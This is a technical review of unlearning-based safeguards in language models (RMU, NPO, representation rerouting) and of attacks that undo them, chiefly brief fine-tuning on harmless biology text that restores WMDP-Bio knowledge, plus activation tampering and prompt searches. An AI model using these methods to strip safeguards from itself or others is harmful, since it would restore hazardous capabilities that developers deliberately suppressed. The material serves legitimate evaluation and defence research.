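# Weight tampering and optimised attacks on unlearning-based safeguards in language models

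## Unlearning as a safety measure, and what an attacker can change

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques that change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some part of its training data. Researchers first developed it for privacy, because a person may have a legal right to have their data deleted after a company has already trained a model on it. More recently, they have applied it to safety. Large language models learn from an enormous sample of the internet, which includes information that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Unlearning for safety uses further training or editing to try to remove this knowledge while preserving everything else the model has learned. However, a model can stop giving an answer while still retaining the knowledge behind it, and an attacker who can change the model has many more ways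 of discovering this than one who can only send it questions.

### Declining and forgetting

The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests without trying to remove what it knows. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developer collects prompts, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. For safety, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is the harmful answer. The resulting model usually declines, but this training gives no reason to think that the knowledge behind the harmful answer is gone. A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a refusal-trained model to comply, only has to bypass the refusal.

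*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes unlearning as a safeguard because attackers can bypass refusals. A developer could instead remove hazardous text from the training data, but a customer with permission to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own data) can put the knowledge back. The provider can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before serving the model. A jailbreak should then produce nothing useful, because unlearned models "lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users".

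The first experiments were encouraging. Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity material from two open-weight models, that is, models whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the right answers to test questions, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would make Yi-34B, the larger of the two models, answer questions it would normally decline. Against the original model the search succeeded in under 50 steps, and against the unlearned version it was still getting gibberish after 2,500. The search experiment used one question from each subject, which is thin support for a general claim of robustness, and other groups have since brought much of the supposedly missing knowledge back. (Some researchers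 also apply unlearning to harmful replies themselves, as a defence against jailbreaks, which is a different aim from removing knowledge.)

What would it mean for the knowledge to be really gone? Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the textbook answer. Split the training data into a forget set, the texts whose content should go, and a retain set, the texts whose content should stay. Now imagine a second model, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Perfect unlearning would turn the original model into something that behaves like this retrained one. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, write the condition for exact unlearning as an equality between probability distributions:

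$$\Pr\big(A(D \setminus D_f)\big) = \Pr\big(U(D, D_f, A(D))\big)$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data, $D_f$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Distributions are needed because training is random, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Retraining a large language model for every deletion costs too much, so practical methods only approximate retraining.

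The definition is even harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, because no developer can list every document that taught a model some virology. Li and colleagues therefore used a sample as the biology forget set, a corpus of research papers related to their test questions, and hoped that removing what it covered would also remove the wider body of related knowledge. For the retain set they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled a retain set of ordinary biology, but unlearning worked better when the forget and retain sets had clearly different content, since retain text close to the forget text tends to teach the removed material back. They had no retrained model to compare with, so they judged the result by benchmark scores instead.

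Defenders and attackers in this field both do much of their training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's existing weights and trains two small, thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, then adds their product to that weight matrix.

### WMDP-Bio and MMLU

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark from Li and colleagues. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing hazardous information, they removed sensitive items and asked instead about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is taken to be whichever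 of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most probable, so it can be scored even on questions it would refuse to answer in conversation.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. To check the public question set as a proxy, they compared it with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

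A model that had lost all its knowledge would also do badly on WMDP-Bio, so evaluators pair that test with MMLU, a general multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A good unlearning method lowers the WMDP-Bio score towards 25% without changing the MMLU score.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters. One was trained with RMU and one with NPO, two unlearning methods explained next. The third was a baseline trained with DPO to refuse requests on the same hazardous topics. The third column below is calculated from the paper's WMDP-Bio figures.

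| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | Share of above-chance accuracy removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 88% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 89% | 52.1% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 93% | 49.7% |

Refusal training, in the bottom row, lowered the score more than either unlearning method did, though it isn't claimed to remove knowledge. Part of the reason may be that Łucki and colleagues trained the DPO and NPO versions on questions in the same four-option format as the test. They did not do this for RMU because they used a version its developers had already published. A WMDP-Bio score near 25% shows that the model's usual way of reaching the answer no longer works, but the model could still hold all the knowledge.

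The MMLU column also understates the damage from unlearning, because an average over 57 subjects hides losses in individual subjects. In Li and colleagues' experiments, overall MMLU accuracy barely changed and accuracy on college biology was largely preserved, but accuracy on introductory virology fell steeply.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports WMDP and MMLU and runs RMU as a baseline on Zephyr-7B, along with the smaller Phi-1.5B. Reusing the same benchmarks and models makes results easy to compare across years, but it also means that much of the evidence about unlearning comes from models far smaller than the ones that raise safety concerns.

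### RMU: scrambling the activations at one layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers these activations along a random direction. The paper that introduced the benchmark is also the usual reference for RMU, but one version of it describes a closely related method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, which computes the direction from the contrast between prompts about a novice and prompts about an expert. The probing and prompt-search results above are for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning.

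1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and choose one layer as the target.
2. Draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of unit length, once, and fix it for the whole of training.
3. Feed the model a batch from the forget set, and measure how far each token's activations at the target layer lie from $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where the number $c$ sets the length of the target vector.
4. Feed both the model and its frozen copy a batch from the retain set, and measure how far their activations at that layer have drifted apart.
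5. Add the two distances, with a weight $\alpha$ on the retain part, adjust the weights to shrink the sum, and repeat.

In the notation of Łucki and colleagues the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

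where $M_\theta(t)$ and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ are the activations of token $t$ in the trained model and in the frozen copy, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$.

Why should this make answers wrong? Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, work it out for the case where training has succeeded, so that every hazardous token arrives at the target layer as $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a little random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Write $g$ for all the layers above the target and $W$ for the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each word in the vocabulary. To a first approximation the scores are then

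$$W g(c\,\mathbf{u}) + W\,\nabla g(c\,\mathbf{u})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The first term is the same for every question and the second is noise, so the upper layers receive almost no information about what the user asked, and their output is unconfident, wrong or nonsensical. The assumption is an idealisation, but it fits the behaviour Łucki and colleagues observed. They describe RMU as very sensitive to keywords and close to a step function. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the distortion begins and persists through every later token, and the model produces gibberish.

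Li and colleagues found that RMU only needs to update the target layer and the two layers just below it. All other weights, including those above the target layer and the final matrix $W$, stay the same. If some of what the model needs to answer a virology question is in those upper layers, RMU cuts off its input but leaves it unchanged, since nothing in the loss rewards erasing it.

RMU also works poorly in the middle and later layers. Its random target has a fixed length $c$, which suits the short activations of early layers, but Dang and colleagues found that the forget part of the loss fails to converge when activations are longer than $c$. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of each text's original activations, which makes unlearning effective at most layers. It still relies on misdirection at a single layer.

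### NPO: making the old answers improbable

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead works through the probabilities of the model's output words. The simplest method of this kind is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on a text, while gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues showed that this leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model quickly loses its general ability and outputs gibberish. Collapse happens because prediction error has no upper limit and the push on an example does not weaken once the model has stopped predicting it, so training keeps moving the model away from where it started.

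Their remedy borrows from DPO, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how closely training stays tied to the original. A forget set supplies rejected replies and no preferred ones. Striking out the $y_w$ term (and changing a constant) leaves

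$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. The multiplier shrinks towards zero as the old answer becomes less probable, so examples that the model has already stopped predicting barely change it further. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is about 0.02 for an answer whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

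The brake weakens as $\beta$ falls, and NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. Łucki and colleagues chose a $\beta$ of 0.05, where the same hundredfold fall still leaves a push of almost 0.9. That may be part of why plain NPO collapsed in their pilot runs on biology, though the breadth of the subject probably mattered too. They added a retain term that rewards correct predictions on retain-set text. The NPO row in the table above shows this combined version. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the forget-set papers and used the correct options as the answers to suppress.

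NPO does not specify a layer or a target activation. Its gradient can reach any weight that the developer leaves trainable, so it may alter the places where knowledge is stored. But the loss depends only on the probability of particular replies, so training can lower it through any internal change that makes those replies less likely, including one that merely blocks the last step before the output. The loss also does not specify what the model should produce instead. Probabilities over the vocabulary must sum to one, so when the exact answer loses probability, other wordings gain it. Shankar and colleagues report that the gain can go to paraphrases with the same meaning.

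In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, NPO lowered the MMLU score by six points, as the table shows. NPO had done better on the kind of task for which Zhang and colleagues designed it, removing biographies of fictitious authors, which are more self-contained than knowledge of biology. There it could forget half of the training data with reasonable results, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

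### Representation rerouting: turning harmful activations sideways

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) takes RMU's idea of working on activations and changes both its target and its purpose. Its method, called circuit breaking, aims to stop a model partway through a harmful reply, whatever prompt triggered it. The main technique, representation rerouting, belongs with the unlearning methods because its loss closely resembles RMU's, although the paper presents it as a way to prevent harmful output, not to delete a body of facts.

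The developer needs two sets of texts. One contains harmful replies with the users' requests taken off, because a refusal-trained model that saw the request would start refusing and never show the activations that matter. The other holds ordinary conversations, plus some refusals so that the model keeps that habit. At each step the developer runs both kinds of text through a frozen original and through a copy with LoRA adapters, and compares the activations. On harmful text the loss is

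$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\ \text{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the rerouting loss has no further effect once the activations reach a right angle. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between old and new activations, as in RMU. Training starts with only the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

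RMU pushes the activations for every hazardous token toward the same arbitrary target. Rerouting requires only that the new activations be at right angles to the old ones. Zou and colleagues also tried random targets, but found that RMU's scale $c$ needed extensive tuning and judged that the right-angle version best balanced robustness with preserved ability. Rerouting trains only the adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Its loss doesn't constrain the length of the new activations or what the model writes once the old direction is gone.

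In the original tests of circuit breakers, the defence cut the rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. These rates are averages over ten conditions, most of them attacks. But *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported complete success against the defence with an attack on the model's numerical inputs.

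### Prompts, fine-tuning services and downloaded weights

How much any of this protects depends on what the attacker can touch.

An attacker with prompt access sends text to a model on the provider's computers and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of candidate words. They can write jailbreaks by hand or have a program try thousands of variations and keep the ones that score best, but they cannot see or alter the model's activations. Li and colleagues had this attacker in mind when they scored their models only on question answering, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU was not meant to withstand stronger attacks.

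A fine-tuning service lets the customer change a model's weights without holding a copy of them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains on them and hosts the resulting model. Besides evading a safeguard with carefully worded prompts, the customer can therefore undo it through training. The provider still decides which data to accept and which training method to run. It can also apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before deploying the model, as Li and colleagues recommend.

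An attacker who downloads the weights can run a private copy without the provider's oversight and fine-tune it on anything, as often as they like. They can read and overwrite the activations at every layer while the model runs, or set chosen weights to zero. Changing weights or internal activations, rather than inputs, is called model tampering. The attacker can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguard. This attack falls between tampering and input attacks because the search needs the weights but produces only text. The developer cannot recall a released model or patch the copies. Li and colleagues suggest an option for closed models, which is to serve the unlearned version to the public and the full version to approved researchers, but this stops making sense once everyone has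 a copy to experiment on.

This concern is more serious because open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

Papers on unlearning often classify attackers as black-box, grey-box or white-box instead. Black-box corresponds to prompt access and white-box to downloaded weights, but grey-box has no clear counterpart. Shankar and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who knows something about the model's structure, or knows that someone has applied unlearning to it. This definition concerns what the attacker knows, so it does not correspond to access through a fine-tuning service. They also note that most published evaluations of unlearning assume a black-box attacker, which understates the threat in most real deployments.

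### When unlearning has failed

Łucki and colleagues propose a test that does not require a retrained model. They argue that, for safety purposes, unlearning has failed if any method can recover significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by updating them on data that has little or no mutual information with the removed knowledge. Reading such data would tell you next to nothing about the answers.

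If a model fails a set of questions but answers them correctly when someone alters its activations while it runs, the facts were still in its weights, because the alteration added no new ones. The same is true if a short course of training on unrelated Wikipedia articles brings the answers back, since the articles could not have taught them. Recovery after training on the forget set itself is less conclusive, because the model may be learning the material afresh. If it recovers the answers much faster than it should be able to learn them from scratch, that can suggest the knowledge remained, but it does not prove it.

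This definition excludes some systems that score very well on WMDP. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, for example, outperforms RMU on the benchmark but leaves the language model unmodified. It places a detector in front of the model and garbles the input whenever the detector finds a forbidden topic. Łucki and colleagues decline to call this unlearning because all the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights and the protection amounts to a safety filter.

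One can object that the test is unfair to RMU, which was offered as protection against people who can only prompt the model, because it gives the attacker the weights. Łucki and colleagues answer that access to the weights is the best way to find out whether knowledge has been removed, and that capable open-weight models make the stronger attacker relevant anyway. Their first point seems right insofar as the claim is about removal, though a provider that serves a closed model might reasonably care less. The test's wording is also somewhat loose. It sets no threshold for "significant", and the experimenters judge how related the data is without measuring it. A retain set of general biology, for example, is by design separate from the hazardous material, but it is closer to that material than an encyclopaedia is. Since a single successful attack is enough for failure, a pass means only that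 the attacks tried so far have not worked.

The test of Łucki and colleagues also does not measure tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard when the attacker can change the model. Defenders of open-weight models have to care about this, because an attacker who wants the knowledge back does not mind whether it was hidden or relearned. Even if a model had truly forgotten the knowledge, an attacker could retrain it on textbooks. A method could therefore pass the test and still have very little tamper resistance.

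Comparing attacks takes a number. The recovered share is the part of the lost accuracy that an attack restores:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the attack} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, a loss of 34.5 percentage points. The original model was 39.4 points above chance, so RMU removed about 88% (34.5/39.4) of its above-chance accuracy. If an attack then raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 50%, it would regain 20.1 of the 34.5 points, a recovered share of 58%. The recovered share is 0% if the attack has no effect and 100% if it restores the original accuracy. It can slightly exceed 100% if the attacked model does better than the original.

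Small differences in recovered share mean little, because the sampling error of a single accuracy score on 1,273 questions is around 1.4 points, or about 4 points of recovered share. The measure becomes erratic when unlearning removed little, because the denominator is then small. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology because the gap between the original and unlearned models is much narrower on the cybersecurity questions, and the results there fluctuate. A high recovered share also does not guarantee a usable model, since the score depends only on which of four letters the model rates most probable. Łucki and colleagues found that some of their best attacks on RMU restored most of the accuracy without necessarily restoring the model's ability to hold a conversation.

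## Fine-tuning that brings unlearned knowledge back

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model, often only briefly, so that the removed knowledge returns. The attacker needs a copy of the weights or an account with a fine-tuning service, but not the original model or the whole forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call an attack "benign relearning" if its training text looks harmless and does not contain the answers the attacker wants. A provider that screens customers' uploads for hazardous material would have little reason to reject such text.

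### What a few steps of training change

Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that makes the training text more probable. Suppose the attacker takes one small step, of size $\eta$, on a text $x$ that does not mention the question $q$ at all. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-probability of the right answer $a$ by

$$\log p_{\theta'}(a|q) - \log p_{\theta}(a|q) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a|q)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

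where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step. The product on the right is large and positive when the changes that help the model predict the text also help it answer the question.

Fine-tuning on a general-biology paper should push a model only weakly towards a hazardous answer it never learned. The effect may be stronger in an unlearned model. If unlearning has put a single obstruction in front of everything the model knows about biology, removing that obstruction makes the paper easier to predict and the hazardous answer easier to reach. RMU comes close to this case, since it distorts the activations at a single layer.

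*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more careful explanation of how fine-tuning can restore knowledge unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods. Unlearning makes the model less likely to express the target knowledge, but it may leave intact the structure that the original exposure created. Fine-tuning on a related corpus can then act more strongly on that structure than on whatever is suppressing it, even if the corpus contains none of the unlearned samples. The theory covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, because its mathematics does not describe pretraining. This limits its relevance here, since language models pick up hazardous biology in pretraining.

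Textbooks could teach any model virology, so relearning shows that knowledge survived unlearning only if the model recovers it faster than a model that never had it could learn it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out the ideal comparison, in which the unlearned model and one retrained without the forget set get the same harmless fine-tuning. The retrained model should not learn the deleted facts, so if the unlearned model recovers them, they must come from something already in its weights.

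*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) made this comparison on knowledge-graph embeddings, much simpler models that represent facts as links between entities and predict missing links from known ones. The retrained model also recovered deleted facts. It had not been trained on them, so it must have inferred them from related facts, and only recovery beyond that level is evidence of hidden knowledge. A language model could presumably infer some answers in the same way. The attacks on hazardous biology described below had no retrained model for comparison, so the case for hidden knowledge depends on how little training text they needed and what that text contained.

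### Ten texts of general biology

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, from WMDP's retain set of general biology, or from Wikipedia. The biology retain set excludes every paper in the forget set, and its developers used keywords to filter out topics related to the test questions.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.4%. The recovered shares follow from the paper's accuracies.

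| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before the attack | 5 forget-set examples | Recovered share | 10 retain-set examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% | 57.0% | 80% |

For RMU and the ten retain-set examples, the calculation is (61.6 − 29.9)/(64.4 − 29.9), or 31.7/34.5. For NPO it is 23.2/34.9.

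After training on ten texts about other parts of biology, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly, a gain of 31.7 points. Training on the five forget-set examples, which were abstracts of papers related to the test, brought back about 410 correct answers. Some of those answers might appear in the abstracts, but five abstracts can't contain several hundred. Łucki and colleagues base their case on this "disproportionately fast" recovery. They did not measure how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it, but with gains this large from so few texts, it is hard to see how that measurement could change the conclusion about RMU.

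The evidence on NPO is less clear. The attack on RMU used plain passages from papers, whereas the attacks on NPO and DPO used four-option questions with the correct answers, the same format the developers had used to suppress the knowledge. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the model relearning to answer questions in that format. But the model still has to pick the right letter, and fine-tuning on ten general biology questions doesn't teach it the answers to the hazardous ones.

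NPO also resisted fine-tuning better than the others, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. But after fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions fully recovered the knowledge, so NPO had made it harder to recover without removing it. Refusal training held up better than RMU in both columns.

The attacks did very little damage to the models' general knowledge. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. After fine-tuning on the five forget-set examples, MMLU scores rose slightly for all three versions (from 57.1% to 58.0% for RMU), so this attack seems to have undone some of the harm unlearning had done to general knowledge.

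### Checking that the attack does not teach the answers

One possible objection is that some answers slipped through the keyword filter, or that the model worked them out from related text. Earlier relearning experiments were open to this objection. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it some questions that those books answer.

Hu and colleagues split the forget set into two parts so that the words they were looking for appeared in only one, then fine-tuned the unlearned model on text from the other. Their first experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of these authors. For each author, they chose one book, held back every pair that mentioned it, fine-tuned on a sample of the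 remaining pairs, and checked whether the model could name the book.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the text of the Harry Potter novels and related discussion, then made it unlearn that material by training it on the same text with substituted labels. The relearning text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the attack counted as a success if the model produced her name. In both experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light.

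I find the invented titles the more convincing of the two.

A model cannot infer the title of a nonexistent book from questions about another book by the same invented author. But Hermione Granger's name is common on the web, so Llama-2 had probably learned it before this experiment. Recovery also became harder with more unlearning. More relearning did not always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell once the attack ran past 40 steps. In both experiments the model had learned the facts in fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to knowledge from pretraining.

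Hu and colleagues therefore also ran the attack on WMDP, using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They picked 15 questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background that answered none of the test questions directly. They then gave the attacked models 70 questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the replies. In one example, the grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after relearning on two public articles. The grade reflects the reply's relevance to the question, so a fluent but wrong answer might also score well.

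Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. They built their datasets so that the two groups of facts were independent and learning the first should not help with the second. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. For knowledge from pretraining, and where unlearning had preserved performance on other tasks, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy with every method.

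That 88% also counts lucky guesses and anything that unlearning left behind, so it isn't a recovered share. On the same measure, the RMU version of Zephyr scores 46% (29.9/64.4) before any attack. An attack that brought it to 88% of its original accuracy would have a recovered share of 78%. The result is still strong, and it is a more direct answer to the sceptic than Łucki and colleagues' experiment because it doesn't depend on a keyword filter.

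Independent facts are harder to recover from some unlearned models. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that relearning two of five topics brought back 3 of 60 answers on the other three after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Within a single topic, relearning on ten questions recovered one of the ten held-out answers. The samples are small, but these recovery rates are far below 88%. In the same paper, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning did worse and returned to 58%, so the choice of unlearning method seems to matter a lot.

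### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the model with each method on 1,600 forget-set texts and up to 1,600 Wikipedia texts, and saved eight versions per method during training. They then ran five input attacks, which search for or write a prompt, and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks perturb the model's internal vectors, one prunes weights, and three fine-tune the model, one on Wikipedia text and two on WMDP's biology texts.

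To choose one version of each method, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score:

$$S_{\text{unlearn}} = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W(\text{chance})}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned model, $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. MT-Bench has half the weight in $U$, and because it grades long written answers, it detects a loss of fluency. The original model scores 0, and a model that performs at chance on WMDP-Bio but keeps its general ability scores 1.

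The table shows the version with the highest score for each method. The middle columns give WMDP-Bio accuracy. The recovered share is for the best tampering attack and is calculated from the rounded accuracies.

| Method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | MT-Bench (out of 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 0.78 | 0.00 |
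| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
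| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Most of these methods appear to resist prompt-based attacks well. Representation rerouting, which has the highest unlearning score, lost only two points to the best input attack, but the best tampering attack brought it back to 66%.

Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. Every fine-tuning run used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples, which was enough to recover more than 30 points of accuracy on every unlearning method that had kept the model useful. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods.

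Some of these runs trained on the forget set itself, so the table is better evidence of tamper resistance than of whether the knowledge had been removed. The same is true of the relearning test in *BLADE* (2026), where two newer methods also did worse after fine-tuning on the TOFU forget set. The single-step result is harder to attribute to new learning, because one update is very little training to produce a 25-point gain across a whole subject.

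TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, is the exception at 36%. Eight of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by no more than ten points. But the model had lost basic fluency, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench against the original's 0.78, and Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for that reason. This may be slightly unfair to TAR, because gradient difference left the model just as incoherent and fine-tuning still brought its accuracy back to 67%. Incoherence therefore doesn't automatically make a model resist relearning. Still, few developers would release a model that can't hold a conversation.

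The ranking of methods is also tentative. RMU was the easiest of three methods to undo on Zephyr-7B, but of the eight tested on Llama-3-8B, only TAR was harder to undo. The two studies used different attacks and training runs, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other base models may behave differently from theirs.

### A thin layer over intact knowledge

In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why so little training can undo so much. They studied models fine-tuned on artificial tasks with known rules, and argued that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that affects whether those abilities show. Further training on a related task can then quickly revive a hidden ability.

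The later results on RMU fit their findings well, although their study was not about unlearning. Fine-tuning on ten texts restored 92% of what RMU had suppressed, far more than the model could have learned from those texts. Łucki and colleagues likewise conclude that unlearning depends on shallow features, as refusal training does.

Some unlearning methods appear to do more than add a thin layer over the knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that recovery became harder as unlearning went further. NPO resisted fine-tuning on ten examples better than RMU did, and the model in *Unlearning That Lasts* recovered few independent facts even after 1,000 steps. The layer may be much thicker in some models, or unlearning may have damaged some of the knowledge underneath, and it is hard to tell which from relearning experiments alone. Another explanation for fast recovery is that unlearning leaves the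 weights at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in any of several directions undoes the unlearning.

Researchers also disagree about what the relearning text must share with the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues emphasise associations in content. In a simplified experiment with pairs of keywords, they found that relearning one keyword was more likely to bring back the other when the two had been more strongly correlated in the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* instead argues that training text revives a forgotten answer when the two have similar syntax. If that is right, paraphrasing the forget set during unlearning should help, because suppression would no longer be tied to one phrasing of the facts.

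The results on Zephyr cannot settle this. The general-biology papers used against RMU resemble the forget-set papers in both subject and style, and the questions used against NPO have the same subject and format as those used for unlearning.

### When Wikipedia text fails

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied variants of RMU that replace its random vector with a meaningful one, such as a direction associated with truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. One variant adds this vector to the activations on forget-set text, so the model loses access to the knowledge and shows more of the chosen behaviour. They then attacked these models with the same fine-tuning settings as Łucki and colleagues. Small numbers of forget-set or general-biology texts fully restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia text did not restore it, which seems to contradict the result from Łucki's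 group.

Much of the conflict comes from labelling. Łucki and colleagues describe the ten general-biology examples as unrelated to the removed knowledge, while Dang and colleagues call the same dataset "forget-relevant" and keep "forget-irrelevant" for Wikipedia. The two studies' results on general biology agree. It is therefore safest to claim only that training on harmless text from the same broad field can undo unlearning, not that training on unrelated data does.

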